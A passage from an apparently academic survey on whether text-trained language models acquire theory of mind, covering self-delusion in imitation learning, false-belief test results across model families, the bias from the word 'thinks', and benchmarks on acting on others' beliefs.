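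The experiments of Foster and colleagues mostly agree with the theory. Programs that imitated a simulated walker or an Atari player fell no further behind the expert in long runs than in short ones. But in a small language task, where the learner had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, it did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues think this is because longer sequences require a more complicated expert, which is harder to imitate.

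They also describe cases where interaction helps enormously for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a bad first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only recordings has to master the first move, while one that can interact may make a poor first move and learn to correct it. Some conversations are probably like this. It is hard to predict exactly how a tactful person would open an awkward discussion, but much easier to learn to say "sorry, that came out wrong".

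In another case, entering one particular situation would immediately show the learner what kind of expert it is supposed to copy. Experts never enter it because they already have that information, but a learner that can explore enters it and finds out. Similarly, records of well-informed people may contain few of the questions that an uninformed learner needs to ask, because people seldom ask about what they already know. Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived, and nobody has shown how common such cases are in real conversation.

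If the main problem is that errors build up, a learner trained on text should get worse as a conversation goes on, especially after it makes a mistake. It should do better if someone replaces its earlier replies with a competent person's. Models do have trouble over many turns, but a long conversation also contains more to keep track of, so replacing the replies is the more informative test. Training on more text should also help, because a lower error rate leaves fewer errors to build up.

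### Taking one's own words as evidence

Another fault does not go away with more text. Suppose a model is trained on transcripts in which doctors name the right illness 90% of the time because they have examined the patient, but the transcripts leave out the examination. The model then has to play the doctor for a patient who is equally likely to have flu or a cold. It has no information to help it decide, and it happens to say "flu".

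When it works out what to say next, the conversation so far contains a doctor's statement that the patient has flu. If the model treats this like any other doctor's statement, the probability of flu becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The model's estimate of the probability of flu has risen from 50% to 90% without any new information about the patient. If it outputs "flu" again and treats this as a second, independent opinion, its estimate rises to about 99%. It should still be 50%, because the model was just as likely to output "flu" for a patient with a cold.

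Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of what the expert did. The records don't include how the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every box the expert opened contained one. The paper calls this self-delusion.

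The remedy is to treat the model's own actions differently from those it observes. In Ortega and colleagues' notation, P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) is the probability after watching the expert choose box 1, and it equals 1. P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) is the probability after the model itself picks box 1 without knowing where the prize is, and it remains ½. The model can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice but not from its own, so after choosing for itself it has to open the box to find out.

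Ortega and colleagues then simulated a learner choosing among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The imaginary expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In the three 20-round runs they show where the learner treated its own choices as if they were the expert's, it settled on the best machine once and on a worse one twice. In one of those two runs, it chose the same worse machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In three runs where it learned only from the payouts, it tried more machines at first and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

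The bias from self-delusion remains however capable the model is and however much data it has, because it does not come from imitating badly. In contrast, Ortega and colleagues point out that the benefit of DAgger over ordinary imitation shrinks if the learner can predict the expert exactly. The results of Foster and colleagues do not remove this bias, because they assume that the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on. Of the arguments for taking part, this one gives the clearest reason why a fault should persist with more text.

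This effect occurs only when the expert had information that the model lacks and the conversation does not reveal. If the patient describes the symptoms in detail, the transcript contains almost as much information about the illness as the doctor had, and the model's earlier guess hardly matters. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical cases. The danger is greatest in short, vague conversations where the model responds confidently before the user has said much.

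Researchers could test this by giving a base model a conversation that contains an unsupported guess and checking whether the guess makes the model more confident. The effect should be larger when the guess comes from someone who would normally know, and smaller when the rest of the conversation is informative. Self-delusion can't explain why a chatbot would drop a correct answer when a user objects, because self-delusion makes a model stick to its earlier statements.

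Ortega and colleagues' proposed solution resembles DAgger. The model makes a choice, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. The model learns to make the expert's choice more likely, but the conversation continues from the model's choice. Recordings of experts can't be used for this, because they don't show what would have happened after a different choice. Even a collection of every possible conversation would not help, since the people in it spoke with knowledge that the model lacks. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called it an open question how a model could learn to avoid the problem from such recordings alone.

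But fixing this may not require each learner to take part. Suppose one copy of a model guesses at illnesses in live conversations, and doctors write down what they would have said instead. The transcripts would contain many confident guesses that turned out to be wrong. A second copy that read them could learn that "flu" from this speaker is very weak evidence of flu, and what a doctor would have said at that point. It would also learn how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. In the comparison between live training and training on transcripts, the two copies might then do about equally well. The gap would then be due to ordinary writing not containing a record of a learner like them making mistakes and being corrected.

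## What language models learn about beliefs from text

Suppose a novelist writes that Anna leaves a letter in her desk and that her husband moves it to the attic while she is out. When Anna comes home to fetch it, she will go to the desk if the novelist has kept track of what she knows. A model that tracks only where the letter is will predict the attic, and pretraining will adjust its parameters to make that mistake less likely. People in novels, news reports and letters generally act on what they believe, so a model can predict text better if it represents who saw what, and it could learn to do so without taking part in a conversation.

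But pretraining rewards any pattern that improves predictions, including cruder ones. People are usually right about where their things are, so naming the real location is correct most of the time. In a story where one person leaves and another moves something, naming the old location is probably correct even more often, because writers have little reason to describe such events unless the first person will be wrong. A good test has to detect models that use either shortcut.

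### A balanced test

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 192 short passages that some of them wrote for a 2023 study of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. In some versions David is out buying snacks when she moves it, and in others he watches her. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to "garage" and "fridge". Each passage mentions both places twice, and the order varies between passages, so a model can't do well by always choosing the first or last place mentioned.

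In 2023, GPT-3's answers depended on whether the character had seen the move, but less than people's did. The 2026 study tested 41 open models, which anyone can download and examine. In 14 of them, the probabilities shifted significantly in the right direction when the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher. Once the researchers allowed for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) made a significant difference.

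Trott and colleagues also asked whether patterns in language could fully account for people's answers. If so, knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve predictions based on a model's probabilities. It improved them a lot for all 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that physical experience, social interaction or innate biology might account for what the models' probabilities didn't explain, but their study can't distinguish between these. The models were also small by current standards, so larger models trained on the same text might explain some of the difference.

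### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the same passages. Their results for OLMo 2 are the most informative because its developers released its training text and copies of the model saved during training. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. "Action" means the last sentence described what the character did, such as going to get the wine.

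| Parameters | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With the action wording, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always gave the object's real location, whatever the character had seen. The 32-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict text, did much better, getting 83% of false beliefs and 75% of true ones right. When the wording used "thinks" instead, it got most true beliefs wrong.

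These percentages reflect both how much a model's answer depends on what the character saw and how readily the model names the old location in any case. Comparing how often the 32-billion model named the old location in each situation separates the two. With the action wording, it did so for 83% of the characters who had missed the move and 25% of those who had watched it, a difference of 58 percentage points. With "thinks", it did so for 98% and 65%, a difference of 33 points. The model therefore used what the character had seen under both wordings, but "thinks" made it more likely to name the old location whether or not the character had seen the move.

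With the action wording, the same difference was 2 points for the smallest model, 4 for the next and 44 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The ability to take account of what a character saw grew steeply with model size, which one would not expect if only interaction could teach it.

However, a large model also needs enough training text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 5 trillion for the OLMo 2 models in the study. The Pythia models performed at chance, even with 12 billion parameters.

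Belief tracking also appears late in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a broad grammar test after training on 0.05% of its text, but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on false-belief tests. Its grammar scores then stayed stable, while its false-belief scores went up and down. Even that 12.5% is far more language than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. So text can teach a model something about beliefs, but much less efficiently than whatever children learn from.

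### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" rather than "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store". Choosing "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Alex is wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition, where using the weaker word implies that the speaker was not in a position to use the stronger one.

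Writers are also selective about which beliefs they mention. Millions of people correctly believe that their milk is in the fridge, but hardly anyone writes this down. A belief becomes worth reporting when it is mistaken or disputed, or when it explains something odd. A model trained only on text therefore gets a skewed sample of beliefs, and it has to learn that skew to predict the text well.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether information tied to the word "thinks" drives the answers of a post-trained, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They ran the model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether the last sentence used "thinks" or an action. They recorded its internal activity at the end of each passage and took the difference between the two. They could then add this "think" signal to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model processed other passages. For each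 scenario, they built the signal from the other 11, so it could not contain details of the story being tested.

Adding the signal associated with "thinks" to action passages made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, just as the word itself does. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages had the opposite effect. Contrary to this pattern, adding the signal to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because doubling the signal disrupted the model. The experiment is good evidence that the signal causes the errors. It does not show how the model acquired the signal, so the explanation from writers' habits is plausible but still an inference.

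Rivière and colleagues found a similar error when they changed the last sentence to ask about Marta, who had moved the wine herself and must know where it is. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model still gave a higher probability to the garage, which was wrong. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had a false belief, as if it had attributed his belief to Marta. The same model could usually report where the object was at the beginning and end of the story, and who had moved it, but it did not reliably use these facts to work out what Marta knew.

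### What post-training changes

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a 2023 study led by Max van Duijn, compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on tests that included figurative language and beliefs about beliefs. Some instruction-tuned models outperformed the children. The study suggested that post-training, by rewarding helpful responses, puts a cooperative pressure on models similar to that in human conversation, where people who take account of what others know get better results and those who never do may be avoided.

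Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea by comparing base models with post-trained versions from six model families. If post-training teaches a model to take other people's perspectives, its performance should improve regardless of what the character saw or how the passage is worded. Instruction tuning improved overall accuracy. It also reduced the effect of "thinks" by making the models better at false beliefs with the action wording, where base models were weakest. But further training for step-by-step reasoning increased the effect again. Reasoning models did well on false beliefs with "thinks" but worse on the other combinations.

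The results for OLMo 2 were no more consistent. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO helped the smaller models with false beliefs, but post-training mostly made no difference for true beliefs, and it made the 32-billion-parameter model clearly worse at them. These results only weakly support the idea of a cooperative pressure. Even a consistent improvement would not have shown that reward was responsible, because a model might improve during supervised fine-tuning just from exposure to more examples of people answering questions.

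Post-training makes a bigger difference when one character has a belief about another's belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests models on stories in which one character is wrong about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to identify what the second thinks the first believes. Base models with up to 32 billion parameters wrongly gave the true colour. Instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters or more passed, and the leading models made no errors. The base models' mistake shows that the "thinks" effect can't be a simple rule of contradicting reality after any mention of belief, because such a rule would have favoured the false colour.

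The paper describes the result as a limit on what base models display when asked to complete a sentence, and does not conclude that they lack the necessary computation. Instruction tuning may have brought out an ability that pretraining had already produced.

### Memorised stories and real ability

The false-belief task is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, so a model's training data may include both the test and its answers. Researchers can check this for OLMo 2. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data and found links to the archive that holds the test passages, but the program that collected the web pages had not captured the passages themselves. Outside researchers cannot check most commercial models this way. Hu and colleagues add that companies may keep updating these models on new test items, so that the models appear to improve without any change in how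 they reach their answers.

Even if a search finds no match, OLMo 2 was probably trained on many stories with the same plot, and it could have learned the plot without learning about beliefs. An article from the Cognitive Science Society about the GPT-3 study raises the possibility that something could pass the task without the ability the task is meant to measure, and suggests using a wider range of tests.

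Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" it: giving the same answers as people, or reaching those answers by the same computation. A program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, without multiplying. Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on their answers, while most denials rest on small changes to a task that expose a different method, so both can be right.

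Researchers can now look directly at how a model reaches its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 14 billion parameters. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on a slightly different passage, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

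One group of heads, in the middle of the network, signalled whether the character's belief still matched the world. A second group, closer to the output, used this signal to look up either the old location or the new one. The middle group was also active in two tasks that didn't involve beliefs. One was about a photograph taken before an object moved. The other was about computer code in which a program copies a list and then changes the original. The copy keeps the old values, much as Anna still believes the letter is in her desk.

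Sahin and colleagues then took the signal from one task and added it to another. The signal from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than the belief task's own signal did, and the signal from the code task had about three-quarters of the effect. The model had evidently learned something general about outdated representations, which memorised false-belief stories can't easily explain.

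This result also bears on the comparison with deaf children. Those who learn to sign late cope with out-of-date photographs but have trouble with out-of-date beliefs, and a model that lacked whatever conversation gives children should show the same pattern. Qwen seems to use much of the same machinery for both, so a deficit confined to beliefs looks unlikely, at least in this kind of task. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some machinery just for beliefs. Because the model was post-trained, the result also can't show what pretraining achieved alone.

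### Beliefs and what speakers mean

Pragmatics is the study of how people mean more than they say, as in the colleague's remark about the locked lab door. To understand them, listeners often need to consider what the speaker knows and wants. If models learn about minds from text, that knowledge should also help them infer what speakers mean.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than tests of general language ability did.

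This correlation could arise just because better models are better at most things. To test this, the researchers looked in 20 of the models for units that responded differently to passages that required reasoning about minds than to similar passages that did not. When they switched off these units, up to 1% of each model's total, performance fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics. The drop was slightly larger than when they switched off the same number of units that did not distinguish the two kinds of passage. Scores on the general language tests did not reliably fall.

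These results suggest that models learn to use some of the same units for understanding beliefs and implied meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that text alone cannot teach a learner to read a speaker's intentions. But these units may not be specifically social. Switching them off also made models worse at tracking where objects were, and the drop in pragmatic ability was not reliably larger than the change in general language ability. Together with Sahin's findings, these results suggest that models learn a general ability to follow changing situations, which they apply to people among other things.

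### Altered tasks and reasoning

Models often fail when researchers alter a familiar story. Sahin and colleagues cite a study by Sclar and others in which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers had searched for stories that models find difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of typical performance, but we would expect anyone who understood the task to score higher.

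Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, perform more consistently when tasks are altered. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and other models on standard tests and 14 newly written questions based on altered tasks. On ten of the 14, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned first and averaged 70% when it did not.

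In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When De Haan and colleagues asked "Why?", it corrected itself. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

This seems to contradict Kouwenhoven and colleagues' finding that training for reasoning made the "thinks" effect worse. But they measured the probability of the next word, which gives a reasoning model no chance to write out its reasoning first, whereas De Haan and colleagues scored written answers. Training for reasoning may strengthen a model's biased first guess while also giving it a way to correct that guess.

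Claude scored zero on the other four altered questions, with or without reasoning. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, presumably because the flower would be in plain view when Adu returned. Newer models may do better. The mistake seems to come from a poor grasp of the physical scene or from recognising the familiar plot too quickly, and practice in conversation would not obviously prevent either.

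### The same bias in people

Trott and colleagues found that adults, like the models, were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks". The effect in adults was about average in size compared with the models'. This suggests that the "thinks" effect does not come from a lack of interaction.

Children make a related mistake. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a pattern that several laboratories have found. Before age four, children tend to fail false-belief tasks and pass true-belief ones. Once they start to pass false-belief tasks, they begin to fail true-belief ones, saying that a character who watched an object move will still look for it in the old place. They usually start passing true-belief tasks again between about eight and ten.

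Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, explain this difficulty by what people normally talk about. People seldom discuss somebody's view of a situation unless that person might be wrong. So when everyone, including Maxi, has just watched the chocolate move and an adult asks where Maxi will look, a child may suspect a trick question. In earlier experiments, the difficulty disappeared when the task used no words, and when the experimenter warned that a "baby question" was coming. It also disappeared when the story included a second character with a false belief, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask the question.

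Fabricius, whose team designed the three-box version of the Maxi task, argues instead that children of this age have no concept of belief yet and follow a simpler rule: someone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Schidelko and Rakoczy tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. When the researchers made the true-belief questions more natural, the children passed them, including in conditions where the simpler rule predicts failure. The dispute continues in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a 2026 paper by Fabricius.

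The comparison between children and models is imperfect. Children make the mistake even when asked where someone will look, whereas larger OLMo 2 models mostly make it after "thinks". Children also outgrow it, while Trott and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" was stronger in larger models. But these children had been talking with responsive people for years, so a lack of interaction can't explain their mistakes. The adults' results lead to the same conclusion, regardless of who is right about the children.

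A bias in how people talk and write about beliefs therefore best explains the "thinks" effect. The effect recurs across models and persists as they grow, so it would pass a careless version of the persistence test. More text of the same kind can't correct it, because that text has the same bias. The writing leaves out the many occasions when people are right about ordinary things. A learner could see those just by watching, so interaction with a partner isn't the obvious remedy either.

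Missing interaction may still explain the rest of the gap between people and the 41 open models. But that gap was found in small models and narrows as they grow, and the leading models pass even the tests about beliefs about beliefs. For literal theory of mind, at least, models trained on text and then post-trained show little gap that missing interaction could explain. To test the explanation from writers' habits more directly, researchers could pretrain a model on text in which people who "think" something are usually right, and see whether the effect of the word disappears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which developers would remove stories in the classic false-belief format from the training text.

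## From knowing what others believe to acting on it

A model that can say where Maxi will look for his chocolate may still fail to use that information to help him. Models often answer questions about someone's beliefs correctly and then act without taking those beliefs into account, a pattern van Duijn and colleagues discuss as the "knowing-doing gap". The effects of missing interaction may show up here, because a learner can find out from written conversations what each speaker believed, but not how people would have reacted to its own replies.

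### Predicting a move and answering it

The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind comes from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player who always answers with paper scores 100, while one who picks moves at random scores about 0. Riemer and colleagues measured how far each model fell short:

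regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) / number of rounds

Perfect play gives a regret of 0, and random play gives about 1.

LLaMA-2 70B, a base model, correctly predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves. If it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted, it would have scored about 95 points out of 100 (a regret of 0.048). It actually scored about 3 points (a regret of 0.971). It could predict that the partner would play rock again and still choose its own moves almost at random. A simple program that keeps a table of which moves have scored well had a regret of 0.083.

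Nothing in pretraining rewards winning, so this is weaker evidence of a gap in a model trained only on text than it looks. A base model continues a game record plausibly, and people who play rock-paper-scissors usually mix their moves. As Riemer and colleagues point out, mixing them evenly is also what game theory recommends against an opponent who might exploit any pattern. The post-trained versions of the LLaMA-2 models predicted slightly less accurately and played slightly better, though the improvement was small compared with its margin of error.

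Riemer and colleagues then told LLaMA-3 70B, a newer post-trained model, what its partner was about to play. The model's regret was still 0.238, or about 76 points. A poor grasp of other minds can't explain this, because the model no longer had to predict its partner's move. It seems to have had trouble combining that move with the payoffs and a long record of earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, it did much better when the prompt contained only the payoffs or only the record.

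A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.074 against a partner with a fixed move, although it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. But its regret rose to 0.906 when the partner's moves depended on the model's. The same model beat the simple program against a responsive partner in a coordination game, so it doesn't fail with responsive partners in general.

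### Using a belief to answer the next question

The gap also appears in very short stories. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 of them, each with three kinds of question on which guessing would give 50%. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. She isn't aware of the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

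| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o apparently judged Mary by what the reader knows about the crisps. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, even when prompted to think step by step. Its written reasoning covered what would be safest but left out the fact that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake.

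The models did much better when the prompt included their own answer to the question about the character's awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the character would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether the action was reasonable. Step-by-step reasoning raised these scores only to 77.2% and 39.4%. The reminder only repeated Claude's own answer, so Claude's main problem was failing to consider the character's knowledge without a reminder. GPT-4o improved less, and even with the reminder it judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

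Predicting what Mary will do is, strictly speaking, still literal theory of mind, because the model isn't interacting with Mary. So models have trouble even before they have to act. Models that pass the classic tests may do badly on these stories because the stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which can signal that someone's perspective matters.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) suggest a deeper cause in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They take a theory of mind to be a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Such a model should work in different settings, and it should be usable both to predict someone's actions from their beliefs and to infer their beliefs from their actions.

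In one task given to GPT-4o in November 2024, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o's predictions of which container he would choose agreed best with a set of rules that took account of his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. The task was easy, however, because always predicting the box would have been right 85% of the time.

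Another task had the same logical structure but used two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. GPT-4o's predictions about the films correlated only moderately with its predictions about the fruit (0.48). Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly strongly between the two tasks (0.78), but its inferences about desires correlated only weakly (0.18). It was also inconsistent within each task. When Muchovej and colleagues had it infer a belief or desire from an action and then gave that inference back to it, it did not always predict the original action.

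The paper concludes that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a consistent theory of mind. But waiting an extra 85 minutes is not obviously equivalent to walking 50 steps, and people might treat the two differently too. The study can't show whether they do, because it deliberately did not use human answers as its standard. It also tested only one model, which is now old.

### Acting on what a partner doesn't know

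If Tomasello is right that children learn about belief by being contradicted, a learner from text should find it hard to keep what it knows separate from what its partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game that depends on this separation. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they must choose the same word without communicating. A choice that people converge on because each expects the other to make it is called a Schelling point.

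Suppose one player is a chef and the other a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "house". The players always know which of them has been told what. If both know the other's profession, they should choose "knife", which fits both professions. If only the chef knows, the surgeon has no reason to think of kitchens, so both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows, "house" is the best choice because it doesn't depend on either profession.

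Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always made the expected choice when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20–30% of games when just one player knew, often because that player failed to allow for the partner's ignorance. When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what their partner knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without this advice. The usual mistake was to choose a word related to the model's own profession.

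Tomasello's theory predicts this weakness. But most of the models that failed were small (1 to 31 billion parameters), and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it generated the scenarios. Each model also played only ten games for each combination of prompt and situation.

The models may instead have a more general difficulty in reasoning about who knows what. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested them on versions of the "muddy children" puzzle, in which each child can see the mud on the other children's foreheads but not on their own. Most models could solve the usual version, even with a new story, but a simple formula is enough to solve it. Accuracy fell sharply in versions where the formula doesn't work and the solver has to keep track of several possible situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these whatever the story. Solving these puzzles doesn't involve dealing with a partner,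 so a lack of practice with partners doesn't obviously explain the failures.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 300 tasks in a simulated household. Agents have access to different rooms, know different things and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can get to the object. After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew. They divided the tasks equally into a standard set and a hard set, and tested seven models. The table gives average results for four of the models.

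| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions correct | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the seven models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap between knowing what others believe and acting on it. Juneja and colleagues produced the hard tasks by giving a task-writing program examples, 90% of which were tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models were better at completing the task than at answering questions about their partners. The margins of error also correspond to about 40 tested tasks in each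 set, not 150.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and found that 37 involved poor handling of who knew what. They had kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information, so trouble with moving around the house is unlikely to explain the results. In one case, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged a partner it could not reach, then sent something irrelevant to a partner it could reach. Planning is hard to separate from theory of mind in cases like this, because the agent has to decide whom to tell, in what order and with how many messages.

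*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity. GPT-5 identified what speakers believed, wanted or felt in 93–95% of cases. Models then received a description of a speaker's state of mind, without the conversation, and had to choose which of four continuations came next. GPT-5 was right 15–17% of the time. Most models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 80–87%.

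Scores well below 25% suggest that the models tended to prefer the wrong answers, which GPT-4o wrote, to the right ones. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with passages from other conversations, scores rose by 44 to 83 percentage points. The questions were answerable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 in a sample right. An expert who co-wrote the study got 80% of them right, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. But people seldom have to predict how a conversation will continue without hearing any of it, and the models did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation.

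Yadav and colleagues also gave weaker models the written reasoning of stronger ones, after hiding any reference to the answer's letter. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning raised Mistral 24B's score on the counselling questions from 5.9% to 60%, whereas GPT-5's raised it only to 7%. Mistral could evidently follow good reasoning about someone's state of mind that it did not produce itself.

Small models also struggle to communicate through behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward, and helps or misleads another agent through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the 11 vision-language models tested, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, could not signal consistently with their bodies. When a model did, its partner tended not to follow the signals. A system with a module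 built to represent others' beliefs succeeded, so the task is possible. The study did not test larger models.

The best models in these studies did much better than the rest, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the failures may not reflect a permanent limit on what models can learn without a partner. But Gemini's results do not show that text was enough, because its post-training went well beyond imitating text.

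### Whether better test scores help users

If literal theory of mind carried over into behaviour, improving a model's test scores should make it more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models either to anticipate what might happen next or to take the other person's perspective. They also fine-tuned the models on theory-of-mind stories with supervised learning and trained Llama with reinforcement learning. These methods improved the models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

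The researchers then had the models work with simulated users on mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding and document editing. None of the methods significantly improved the results, and Llama's physics score fell by 6.6 percentage points after fine-tuning. The methods were more useful in simulated emotional support. Each of the two prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's ratings for ethical conduct fell after either kind of training.

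Finally, 100 people each had a three-round conversation about a problem they could relate to, such as academic pressure. In each round, they ranked replies from the original model and the modified versions without knowing which was which. Their rankings showed no significant preference in either model family.

These results suggest that more practice with stories about beliefs is not a reliable way to improve a model's conduct. This is some evidence that the gap in functional theory of mind would persist with more text of that kind, though only for two models that are no longer among the best. Understanding people may still be useful in conversation. Solving a mathematics problem may require little of it, and the improvement in GPT-4o's emotional support may have been too small for users to notice.

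### Asking what someone means

People often don't know what someone means, and they use conversation to find out. In one English lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or a mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 replied that being the leader of the class was a big responsibility. It skipped a step in conversational grounding by not checking what the student meant.

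*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with people's in 300 human conversations, in which one person was teaching, supporting or trying to persuade the other. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote the next message based on the conversation so far. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a request for clarification, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement such as "I see".

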